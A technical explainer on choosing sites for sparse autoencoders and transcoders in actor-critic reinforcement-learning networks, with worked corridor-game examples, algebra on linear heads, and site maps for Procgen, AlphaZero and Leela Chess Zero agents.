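# Where to attach sparse autoencoders in actor-critic networks

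## Actor-critic networks and sparse autoencoders

Actor-critic methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards. An actor-critic agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In many agents, the actor and critic share the early layers of one neural network, called the shared torso. The network then splits into a policy head, which outputs action probabilities, and a value head, which outputs the expected return or game result. In a decoupled network, the actor and critic share no layers.

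A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers fit to the internal activity of another, much more complex network that has already been trained. The SAE reconstructs an activation vector (the list of numbers that a layer outputs for one input) from a few active units out of many. Researchers hope that each unit corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a threatened queen or a nearby wall. An SAE describes only the activation tensor it was fitted to, called its site, and an actor-critic network has several candidate sites.

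### A game in a corridor

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4. A coin worth 1 lies on square 0 and a gem worth 2 on square 4. The agent starts on square 1 and moves one square left or right per turn, and the game ends when it picks up either item. The state $s$ is the agent's square, the action $a$ is left or right, and the reward $r$ is zero until the pick-up. These letters are standard, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) also uses them.

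The return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every turn of delay. If $\gamma = 0.9$, going left at once has a return of 1, while going right for three steps has a return of $0.9^2 \times 2 = 1.62$.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the agent goes left or right with equal probability on square 1, and always goes right on squares 2 and 3. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from a state under that policy, so $V(1) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1.62 = 1.31$, $V(2) = 1.8$ and $V(3) = 2$. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the value of the state. On square 1, going right has an advantage of $+0.31$ and going left has an advantage of $-0.31$.

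Squares 2 and 3 call for the same action but have different values, so an accurate critic must distinguish them even though an actor doesn't have to. The actor and critic therefore need different information about the state even in this small game, which is why it could matter where the sparse autoencoder is attached.

### How PPO trains the two parts

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, a widely used way to train such agents. The algorithm runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, uses the critic to estimate the advantage of each action taken, makes several passes of gradient ascent over the collected data, and starts again. The simplest advantage estimate compares the value before a step with what followed it:

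$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

For a step right from square 1, this gives $0 + 0.9 \times 1.8 - 1.31 = 0.31$, as before. Longer estimates also add the $\delta$ of later steps, with shrinking weights.

The policy part of the objective raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, within limits. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

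$$L^{CLIP} = \min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. In the corridor, the term for going right grows until the probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6. There $\rho$ reaches 1.2 and the term goes flat, so the update has nothing to gain from a larger change. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and $-0.39$ with neither clipping nor another penalty.

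The critic learns by a squared error, $L^{VF} = (V(s_t) - V_t^{targ})^2$, where the target is an estimate of the return. If actor and critic share parameters, the algorithm has to train them on one combined objective:

$$L = L^{CLIP} - c_1 L^{VF} + c_2 S$$

$S$ is the policy's entropy, a bonus for retaining some randomness so that the agent keeps exploring, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed weights.

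Under this formula, the weights in the policy head receive gradients only from the policy and entropy terms, and those in the value head only from the value term. The shared torso receives the sum of all three. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that what a shared torso learns for one objective can help the other, but that the gradients may differ in scale and direction, which complicates training. A larger $c_1$ should give the critic more influence over what the torso represents.

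A PPO agent may or may not have a shared torso. In their robotics runs, Schulman and colleagues shared no parameters between the policy and value function, so $c_1$ was irrelevant. In their Atari runs, they set $c_1$ to 1 and $c_2$ to 0.01.

After training, a PPO agent can play without its value head, because the agent doesn't use that head's output to choose actions. Value-related activity in a shared torso can still affect actions, because the policy head takes the same activations as input.

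### AlphaZero-style networks

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, also has an actor and a critic but trains them on different targets. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes one network that takes a board position $s$ and outputs a vector of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a number $v$, the expected result of the game.

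The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each move rather than simply playing the most probable one. The search builds a tree of possible continuations by simulating them one after another. At each position in the tree, the simulation selects a move that has a low visit count, a high probability in $\mathbf{p}$ and a high average $v$ over the positions reached through it so far. In training, each search ran 800 simulations. The visit counts at the root then give a new distribution over moves, $\pi_{search}$. For example, if 600 simulations began with one move and 200 with another, $\pi_{search}$ could give them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, whatever probabilities the network had output.

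AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way. The final result $z$ is $-1$ for a loss, 0 for a draw and $+1$ for a win, and training minimises

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi_{search}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term fits the value to the game's result, the second fits the move probabilities to those from the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. The improved network guides the next searches, and their results train it further. The network greatly narrows the search. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it beat, examined 70 million.

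Unlike PPO, AlphaZero therefore uses its critic during play. In both algorithms, the critic's estimates help set the actor's training target, through the advantages in PPO and through the search in AlphaZero. A decoupled actor could thus learn something about value without sharing any layers with the critic.

### Superposition

Interpreting such a network one neuron at a time rarely works. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Robot policies pose the same difficulty. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that one quantity, such as the gripper's action, spreads over several coordinates of a layer, and that each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities.

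The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more quantities than it has neurons by giving each quantity its own direction in activation space. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three facts about the corridor: the coin is one step away (square 1), the gem is one step away (square 3), or neither is (square 2). Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, but the network can use $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. Because only one of the facts holds at a time, the activation shows which one it is.

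If several features were often active at once, their directions would interfere. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore concludes that superposition is useful only when each feature is active on few inputs. This sparsity also makes it possible to recover the directions, by searching for a set of directions such that each activation can be reconstructed from just a few of them.

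### The sparse autoencoder, with one vector by hand

An SAE performs that search. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of non-negative numbers, one per feature, and its decoder adds up the decoder directions $d_i$ of the active features:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The encoder weights $w_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the biases $b_i$ and $b_{dec}$ all come from training. A feature in this sense is a unit with an activation strength $f_i$ and a direction $d_i$, and the features of one SAE together form its dictionary. With decoder directions of length 1, the usual loss is

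$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is proportional to total feature activation, which pushes most features to zero.

This example uses the three corridor directions as the dictionary, sets the encoder weights equal to the decoder directions, and encodes $x = (0.9, 0.2)$. For the L1 version, each encoder bias is $-0.2$ and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The last column shows top-k sparsity with no bias and $k = 1$.

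| Feature | Direction | Direction · $x$ | L1 code | Top-k code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin one step away | $(1, 0)$ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Gem one step away | $(0, 1)$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither one step away | $(-0.6, -0.8)$ | $-0.7$ | 0 | 0 |

The L1 code rebuilds $x$ as $(0.7, 0)$. The squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$ and the penalty is $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$, so the loss is 0.36. An activation of 0.9 would halve the error to 0.04 but raise the penalty to 0.36 and the loss to 0.40, so training favours 0.7. This side effect, where the L1 penalty makes activations smaller than the best reconstruction needs, is called shrinkage. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) discusses it.

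Top-k sparsity avoids the penalty. In the version that *Beyond Task Success* (2026) applies to robot policies, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features in advance. In the example, the code keeps 0.9 and the error is 0.04.

Either kind of dictionary can contain dead features, which are active on practically no input. If a feature's encoder output before the ReLU is negative on every input, the ReLU passes no gradient back to it and ordinary training cannot revive it. Bricken and colleagues reset the encoder weights of dead features to match data points that the SAE reconstructed poorly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a feature as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens (pieces of text), and reports that an auxiliary loss removed almost all dead features.

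### Anthropic's dictionaries as the model

Two Anthropic studies set the pattern for later work. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues took a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP (feed-forward) layer and trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from that layer. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and examined one with 4,096 features in detail.

About eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the features in the three dictionaries were dead, so the largest had fewer than 12 million working features.

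For each interpretation, they wanted evidence that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour in a way that fits the interpretation. In an actor-critic network, the effect of changing a feature can be tested on two outputs, the policy and the value.

Templeton and colleagues attached their sparse autoencoders to the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, halfway through the model. The residual stream was smaller than the MLP layer, so it required less compute. They also expected this choice to reduce the problem of features spread over several layers, and thought the middle of the model was likely to hold abstract features. These reasons are sensible for a language model with one kind of output, but they apply only partly to a network that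 splits into an actor and a critic.

SAEs can find recognisable game concepts. Karvonen and colleagues fitted more than 500 SAEs to a chess model and more than 500 to an Othello model, and found features for a knight on f3, a rook attacking a queen, and pins. Both were language models that predict the next move in a written game record, and neither had a critic. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to an acting agent, using a game in which the agent selects shapes and buckets. It fits an SAE to the agent's policy embeddings and also trains the sparse code to predict the action scores. The study covers only one site, and its training objective favours information about actions.

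### Transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary with a different target. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains one to approximate an MLP layer: the encoder takes the layer's input $x$, and the decoder predicts the layer's output. The loss, as *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) writes it, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{y} - \mathrm{MLP}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

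with $z$ for the sparse code and, here, $\hat{y}$ for the predicted output. An SAE breaks down what is present at one point in the network, whereas a transcoder breaks down what a layer does between two points. On the first layer of a value head, for instance, a transcoder would describe how that layer turns torso activity into something closer to a value estimate.

### Several sites, one agent

Suppose a researcher fits an SAE near the end of the corridor agent's policy head and finds no feature for the distance to the gem. The actor doesn't need that distance on squares 2 and 3, so the policy head may have discarded it while the value head still uses it. Alternatively, the information may be present in the policy head, but the SAE may have failed to learn a feature for it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of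 138 studies, lists four possible reasons for a failed search: the chosen representation, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data and the encoding procedure. It also warns against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent.

There is little direct evidence on where to attach sparse autoencoders in an actor-critic network. No known study has trained them on the torso, policy head and value head of the same agent. A feature absent at one of these sites may be present at another, so the choice of site should depend on what the researcher wants to find.

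## Listing the possible sites and what each can contain

Before fitting a dictionary, a researcher can make a site map, which lists the network's tensors and their shapes, by running a single observation through the network and recording every intermediate result. The map should show whether each tensor is in the shared torso or in a head, because a change to a torso site can alter both the policy and the value, while a change inside a head can alter only that head's output. For each site, the map should also show the narrowest tensor between the observation and the site, which limits what the site can contain.

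### A Procgen agent

Procgen is a set of video games with randomly generated levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on several of them in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), including a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. The torso is a convolutional network based on the IMPALA design, but without its recurrent memory. The paper describes the actor and critic as feedforward networks on top of this shared torso. It does not specify whether these heads have hidden layers.

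In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these maze agents, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through the network, they recorded 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers.

Public implementations of the same design show how the torso can end. In duo-ai's *Source code for duo_ai.models.impala*, the output of the third convolutional block passes through a ReLU, one fully connected layer and another ReLU. The resulting vector has 256 numbers, according to duo-ai's documentation, and duo-ai's *Source code for duo_ai.models.ppo* computes the action scores from it with a single linear layer. Another library's version, in Syllabus' *Example Models*, also defaults to 256 numbers, but its convolutional layers have 16 or 32 channels, far fewer than the 128 in the maze agent. Networks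 with the same name can differ, so the map of sites has to come from the code of the agent under study.

The following map combines the maze agent's measured shapes with the ending from the public code, assuming a linear value head as well:

| Site | Shape | Total numbers | Outputs it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 64×64×3 | 12,288 | Policy and value |
| Middle of the torso | 16×16×128 | 32,768 | Policy and value |
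| Last torso vector | 256 | 256 | Policy and value |
| Action scores (logits) | One per action | 5 or 15 | Policy |
| Value | 1 | 1 | Value |

A residual block adds the output of a side branch to the block's input, so the branch and the sum are different sites. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, compared them in a maze agent whose layers multiply two linear functions instead of applying a ReLU. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on each site's activations from 2,000 mazes with cheese on one particular square and 2,000 mazes without cheese. The probes' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were at least 99.88 out of 100 on every sum but between 0 and 69 on the six branches. On balanced data, a probe that always answers "cheese" scores 67 and one that never does scores 0, so most of the branch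 probes had learned little or nothing. A dictionary fitted to a branch could therefore miss the cheese even though it is easy to detect in the sum one step later.

### What linear heads read

If both heads are linear, simple algebra shows which parts of the last torso vector $h$ matter. Let $w_i$ be the policy head's weights for action $i$, and $u$ the value head's weights:

$$\ell_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i, \qquad \pi(i|s) = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad V(s) = u \cdot h + c$$

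The numbers $\ell_i$ are the logits, and the middle formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. Adding a constant $k$ to all logits multiplies the numerator and denominator by $e^k$, so the probabilities stay the same. Only differences between logits matter. With 15 actions, the number in Procgen's standard interface, 14 differences determine the policy:

$$\ell_i - \ell_{15} = (w_i - w_{15}) \cdot h + (b_i - b_{15}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 14$$

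The policy therefore depends on $h$ along at most 14 directions, and the value depends on it along one. Together these directions span at most 15 of the 256 dimensions, and a change to $h$ orthogonal to all of them affects neither output. Mini and colleagues count only five actions for the maze agent, which would reduce the total to at most $4 + 1 = 5$ dimensions.

For a smaller example, suppose the corridor agent's last torso vector has four numbers, and the heads have these weights and no biases:

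| Component of $h$ | Weight for right | Weight for left | Weight for value | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | $-1$ | 0.5 | Policy and value |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Neither |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Value |
| $h_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

With $h = (0.5, 1, 1, 3)$, the logits are 1.5 for right and 0.5 for left, the probability of going right is 0.73, and the value is 1.25. Raising $h_2$ from 1 to 2 changes the logits to 2.5 and 1.5, but the probability remains 0.73. The largest component, $h_4$, has no effect. An SAE fitted to $h$ would still learn features for $h_2$ and $h_4$ if they varied across states, because its loss weights reconstruction error equally in every direction.

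If activations in the 256-number vector varied equally in all directions, only about 6% (15/256) of the variance would lie in the 15 dimensions that affect the outputs. Most of what the dictionary reconstructed would then have no direct effect on the policy or the value. The real share could be higher or lower, and a researcher can measure it before fitting the dictionary by projecting recorded activations onto those 15 dimensions.

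The gradient of the PPO objective with respect to $h$, which trains the torso, is also a weighted sum of the 14 differences and $u$, so the objective does not directly affect the component of $h$ orthogonal to them. That component can still vary a lot, for example because of the random initial weights or as a side effect of how earlier layers compute the part the heads use. The heads' weights also change during training, so a direction that once mattered may no longer matter.

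An actor may need even fewer directions than the algebraic maximum. Oozeer and colleagues broke down an agent's last hidden layer into the input directions that contribute to each action's score. When they kept only the most important direction for each action, the agent still solved nearly all test mazes. Maze completion is a coarse test, because an agent can still reach the cheese when its action probabilities have changed considerably.

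The count of 15 applies only to the last torso vector. Earlier sites are followed by nonlinear layers, which can turn a change in almost any direction into a change in the outputs.

Linear heads also have no hidden activations on which to train a separate dictionary. The policy head's input is the last torso vector, and its output is the logits, which a researcher can read directly. The value head's output is a single number. An SAE fitted to the "policy head" of such an agent would decompose either the torso vector or 15 logits whose meanings are already known. Comparing dictionaries from a torso, a policy head and a value head requires an agent whose heads have hidden layers. With decoupled networks, a researcher can instead compare dictionaries from the actor and the critic.

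### Why a head cannot add information about the state

A layer after the split computes its activations from the torso's output. If two states produce the same torso output, they must produce the same activations in every later layer, so no head can tell them apart. Information theory expresses this with mutual information, $I$, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. For any function $g$ that a head computes,

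$$I(s;\, g(h)) \le I(s;\, h)$$

This is the data-processing inequality, and it also applies inside the torso. The middle of the maze agent's torso has 32,768 numbers and the observation has only 12,288, but the torso can't contain more information about the state than the observation does.

A head can, however, lose information. Suppose the corridor game sometimes swaps the coin and the gem, and the agent's behaviour is the same in mirror image. There are then six states in which it has to act:

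| Gem's position | Agent's square | Probability of right | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 1 | 0.5 | 1.31 |
| Right end | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Right end | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Left end | 3 | 0.5 | 1.31 |
| Left end | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the six states are equally likely, identifying the state takes $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits. The policy output has three possible settings, each shared by two states, so it gives $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. The value output also gives 1.58 bits, but not the same information. The value alone doesn't show which end the gem is at, and the policy alone doesn't show whether an agent moving towards the gem is one step away or two. Together, the two outputs separate the states into five groups, so the torso must distinguish at least five. In general, a shared torso must contain everything that either head uses, while each head can drop what only the other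 uses.

The argument holds only if the head has no other input. If a network also feeds the observation or a memory directly into one head, that head may contain information that the torso's output lacks. The site map should therefore include every connection that bypasses the torso.

The inequality also doesn't show how easily a researcher can extract the information. A head may combine several numbers from the torso into one clear direction, so an SAE could find a feature in the head that an SAE of the same size missed in the torso.

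The cheese probes are a warning against confusing the two. Oozeer and colleagues measured an F1 score of 100 after the last residual block, 68.36 at the fully connected layer that follows, 81.20 at the logits and 2.73 at the value output. If the logits are a linear function of the fully connected layer, as the layers' names suggest, the rise from 68.36 to 81.20 can't be a gain in information. It can't even be a gain in what a linear probe could detect. Any probe with weights $p$ on the logits $Wh + b$ is equivalent to a probe with weights $W^\top p$ on $h$, because

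$$p \cdot (Wh + b) = (W^\top p) \cdot h + p \cdot b$$

So a probe at least as good existed at the fully connected layer, but training didn't find it. SAE training can fail in a similar way.

### AlphaZero's map

AlphaZero's heads do have hidden layers. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched several of its layers for chess concepts. The torso of their network has 19 residual blocks, and they number the layers as follows:

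| Layer | Part of the network | Shape | Total numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Board and game information | 8×8×119 | 7,616 |
| 19 | Last torso layer | 8×8×256 | 16,384 |
| 20 | Value head | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | Value head | 256 | 256 |
| 22 | Value output | 1 | 1 |
| 23 | Policy head | 8×8×256 | 16,384 |
| 24 | Policy output | One score per possible move | Number of possible moves |

The network splits after layer 19, so layers 20 and 23 both take that layer's output as their input. The numbering continues from one branch to the other, although layer 23 doesn't receive input from layer 22.

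The shapes suggest very different limits for the two heads. Layer 23 is as large as layer 19, so its size doesn't force it to discard anything. Layer 20 has only 64 numbers, as many as a single channel on an 8×8 board would have. A linear map from 16,384 numbers to 64 must send at least 16,320 dimensions to zero. Two positions that differ only along those dimensions give the rest of the value head the same input. Layer 21 is wider, but it is computed from layer 20 and can't restore what was lost. Schut and colleagues found that layer 21's 256 numbers spanned only 86 to 88 dimensions over their sample of positions.

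Still, 64 numbers can represent a lot about a chess position, and we can't tell from the shapes which details are lost. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction in each layer that indicates whether a particular type of piece is on the board. They took positions from grandmaster games and made a copy of each with the piece removed. On held-out pairs, the original scored higher than the copy 99% of the time in layers 19 and 23, 98% in layer 20 and 95% in layer 21. The value head therefore seems to retain most of this information. However, removing a piece usually also changes who is winning, so a direction that represents only the balance of material could also separate many of the pairs.

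With only a few training examples, the directions in layer 20 did somewhat worse than those in layer 23, though the difference wasn't significant. Schut and colleagues speculate that the value head may no longer need to represent a specific piece and could, for example, combine bishops and knights into one concept. If so, an SAE fitted to layer 20 would find a feature for the combined group, and separate features for bishops and knights would exist only in the torso or policy head.

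In layers with a board shape, an SAE can take either the whole board or one square at a time as input. For layer 19, this means either one vector of 16,384 numbers or a separate vector of 256 numbers for each square. A whole-board SAE can use a single feature to describe a pattern across distant squares, but it may have to learn the same local pattern once for each location. A per-square SAE can reuse a feature such as "a knight is here" on all 64 squares, but it can find a pattern across squares only if the network has already encoded the pattern in one square's vector.

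### Leela Chess Zero's map

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, and its recent networks are transformers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) studies one of them, BT4, which represents a position as 64 tokens, one for each square, each with its own activation vector. Every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between squares, and an MLP, which processes each square separately. Lin and colleagues fitted transcoders to the MLPs and a related kind of sparse dictionary to the attention modules, so their sites are computations throughout the torso.

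The policy head scores a move from its source square and its target square. In simplified form, with $x_i$ for the vector on the source square, $x_j$ for the one on the target square, and $Q$ and $K$ for learned matrices, the score is

$$\ell_{i \to j} = (Q x_i) \cdot (K x_j)$$

Adding a feature's direction $d$ to the source square changes a move's score by $(Qd) \cdot (K x_j)$. The change depends on what the target square contains, so the same feature can raise the score of one move and lower that of another. Unlike the linear head of the Procgen agent, this head has no fixed direction for each action. Changing one square at the end of the torso directly affects only the scores of moves that start or end there, though the probabilities of other moves also shift because all the probabilities must sum to 1.

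Lin and colleagues found that the information that matters most for a move gradually gathers on its source and target squares across the torso's layers. In layer 14, they found features for the source and target squares of the network's preferred move, as well as features for positions with a high or low predicted value, which are active across the whole board. A late torso site can therefore contain features related to both the policy and value outputs, although a feature that is active when the value is high doesn't necessarily cause the high value.

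Leela's value head outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and the expected result is the probability of a win minus that of a loss. A position with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has an expected result of 0.4, and so does one with 0.4, 0.6 and 0. AlphaZero's single value could be the same for both positions, but Leela's head has to output different probabilities for them. Its hidden layers may therefore contain features for how likely a draw is, which are less useful in a critic with a single output.

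### Decoupled networks

In a decoupled agent, the actor and critic have separate sets of sites, and the observation is the only tensor they share. Each network can retain or discard any part of the observation, regardless of what the other uses. In the corridor game with swapped items, the critic could discard which end the gem is at in its first layer, as long as it retained the distance. In a shared network, the critic receives this information from the torso even if it doesn't use it.

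If both networks end in a linear layer, the earlier count applies to each separately. With 15 actions, the actor's output depends on at most 14 directions in its last hidden vector, and the critic's output depends on only one direction in its own. If the critic's vector has 256 numbers, changes in the other 255 dimensions don't change the value. A dictionary for this vector could therefore contain many features that describe the state accurately but have almost no effect on the value.

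The separation also makes causal tests easier to interpret. In a decoupled PPO agent, changing the activations in either the actor or the critic can't alter the other network's output for the same observation. Any value-related feature in the actor is therefore part of the actor's own computation. A researcher can fit dictionaries to the two networks at the same depth and compare them. If the dictionaries differ, the cause could be that the networks were trained separately, as well as that choosing actions and estimating rewards place different demands on them.

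## Fitting dictionaries that can be compared across sites

Two dictionaries can differ, even at the same site, because of their training data, width, sparsity or random starting weights. A researcher can attribute a difference between a torso dictionary and a value-head dictionary to the sites only if everything else is as equal as possible. No existing study covers a torso and both its heads, so the procedure below combines steps from work on language models, board-game models and small policies.

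### Collecting the states

All sites should be recorded on the same states, ideally in the same forward pass. The agent's own play is the natural starting point because it contains the states the agent usually encounters. But in the original corridor game the gem is always at the right end, so a feature for "the gem is to the right" and a feature for "the right end is near" could be active on the same squares. Altered levels, such as the version with swapped items, separate the two. Results from these levels should be reported separately because the agent may never have trained on them.

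For a program that searches, the data should also include positions from the search tree. AlphaZero's critic has to evaluate many positions that neither side would allow in a real game, such as those after a blunder. A dictionary fitted only to played games would be trained on few of these.

Consecutive frames of a video game are often nearly identical. If a researcher splits frames at random into training and test sets, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training set, and the test score is too high. Whole episodes should therefore go to one set or the other. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) did this for small game-playing policies, using 800 episodes of a bargaining game for fitting and 400 for evaluation. Near-copies also distort the loss. If the agent spends half of each episode waiting for a door to open, half of the training data shows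 it waiting. Keeping every tenth frame, or dropping frames that barely differ from the last one kept, reduces this.

Rare but decisive states have the opposite problem. Suppose a feature for "about to be caught" is active in 1 state out of 1,000, and omitting it adds 1 to the squared error in each of those states. The average error then rises by 0.001. Including a background-colour feature that is active in half the states and reduces the error by only 0.01 in each would lower the average by 0.005, so an SAE with room for only one of the two would learn the background colour.

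Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this bias on artificial data. They generated vectors of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and fitted SAEs with the correct width and sparsity. When some directions were much more frequent than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. But the top-k design recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

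Collecting more of the same data doesn't change the proportion of decisive states, so they need extra weight. One way to find them is to look for large positive or negative values of $\delta_t$ from PPO's advantage estimate, which mean that the critic's expectation changed sharply within one step. The test set should still include an unweighted sample of ordinary play.

### Choosing the unit

For a layer with a board or image shape, using one input vector per state or one per square also affects how to count active features. With $k = 8$, a whole-board SAE describes a position with at most 8 active features, while a per-square SAE can use 8 on each of 64 squares, or 512 in total. A hidden layer in AlphaZero's value head outputs one vector per position, so researchers comparing it with a per-square torso dictionary should count active features per state at both sites.

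A per-square SAE also gets 64 training vectors from each position, but they aren't independent, because they share a position and neighbouring squares often contain related information. The number of distinct games is a better measure of how much data there is.

Averaging over the squares would give every site a single vector per state, but it would discard location. A knight on f3 and a knight on c6 could produce the same average, even though they require different moves.

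### Normalising each site

Activations can be much larger at one site than at another. If they are ten times larger, the squared error is 100 times larger but the L1 penalty only ten times, so the same $\lambda$ has a tenth of its former influence. A simple remedy is to subtract the site's mean activation $\mu$ and divide by one number $s$:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \text{the average of } \|x - \mu\|^2$$

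The average squared length is then 1 at every site, and the average squared reconstruction error equals the fraction of variance that the dictionary does not explain. Both $\mu$ and $s$ should come from the training states only. The reconstruction must be converted back to the original scale before it goes into the network.

Dividing by a single number preserves the relative sizes of different directions, whereas whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. The effects of whitening vary. In one of Xiao and Wilson's language-model tests, SAEs fitted to the hidden activations explained 64% of the variance and SAEs fitted to whitened data only 22%, both measured on the same scale. On artificial data, however, whitening was better than Xiao and Wilson's proposed method at identifying which known factors were active in 34 of 36 comparisons. Although no method is best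 everywhere, all sites should get the same one.

### When a layer feeds two heads

Xiao and Wilson mainly study the linear layer that turns hidden activations into action or token scores. If this layer multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error in the second. An SAE trained on the scores will therefore mainly fit the amplified direction. Xiao and Wilson constructed coordinates that remove this amplification but keep the same information about the decision.

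In artificial data with an amplification ratio of 100, the new coordinates raised the average cosine similarity between the learned and true directions from 0.51 to 0.91. These true directions were defined before the amplification. When Xiao and Wilson defined them in the space of the scores instead, the similarity was lower with the new coordinates (0.48) than without them (0.84). On real policies, whose true directions are unknown, the new coordinates raised the explained variance of the action scores from 0.88 to 0.91 in the bargaining game and from 0.77 to 0.86 in a card game, though it fell slightly for one of the three card-game policies.

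These experiments included no value head, but the algebra matters when one torso vector feeds two heads. In the four-number corridor example, the policy depends only on $h_1$, while the value is $0.5h_1 + h_3$. A dictionary fitted to the action scores could contain nothing about $h_3$. Fitting it to both the scores and the value would retain $h_3$, but the weight on value errors would depend on the arbitrary units of reward. If the designer had multiplied all rewards by 10, value errors would count 100 times as much, although the best policy would be the same. It is safer to fit the dictionary to the torso activations and then measure what each head loses.

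### Width and sparsity

Giving every site the same number of features looks fair but isn't. Here is what 4,096 features would mean at three AlphaZero sites, counting encoder and decoder weights:

| Site | Numbers per vector | Features per number | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value head, layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 0.5 million |
| Policy head, layer 23, per square | 256 | 16 | 2.1 million |
| Policy head, layer 23, whole board | 16,384 | 0.25 | 134 million |

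The value-head dictionary has 64 features per input dimension, while the whole-board dictionary has fewer features than input dimensions. Xiao and Wilson had the same problem when they fitted 64 features to six label scores and to the hidden layer before them. The first dictionary had 838 parameters and the second had 115,648, and they caution that the two were not matched.

A fixed ratio of features to dimensions isn't fair either, because a layer's size is a poor guide to how much it contains. The activations in AlphaZero's layer 21, for example, spanned only about a third of its dimensions. Four features per dimension would give layer 20 only 256 features and the whole-board site 65,536.

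Sparsity has a similar problem. An SAE with 128 features, one for each direction along each axis, can reconstruct any vector of 64 numbers exactly with at most 64 active features. Perfect reconstruction with $k = 64$ is therefore uninformative at layer 20 but would be remarkable at a site with 16,384 numbers. The wrong $k$ can also prevent an SAE from learning the true features. In an experiment on artificial data that Lamsiyah and colleagues report, a top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of the true features with $k = 20$ but only 23.4% with $k = 50$.

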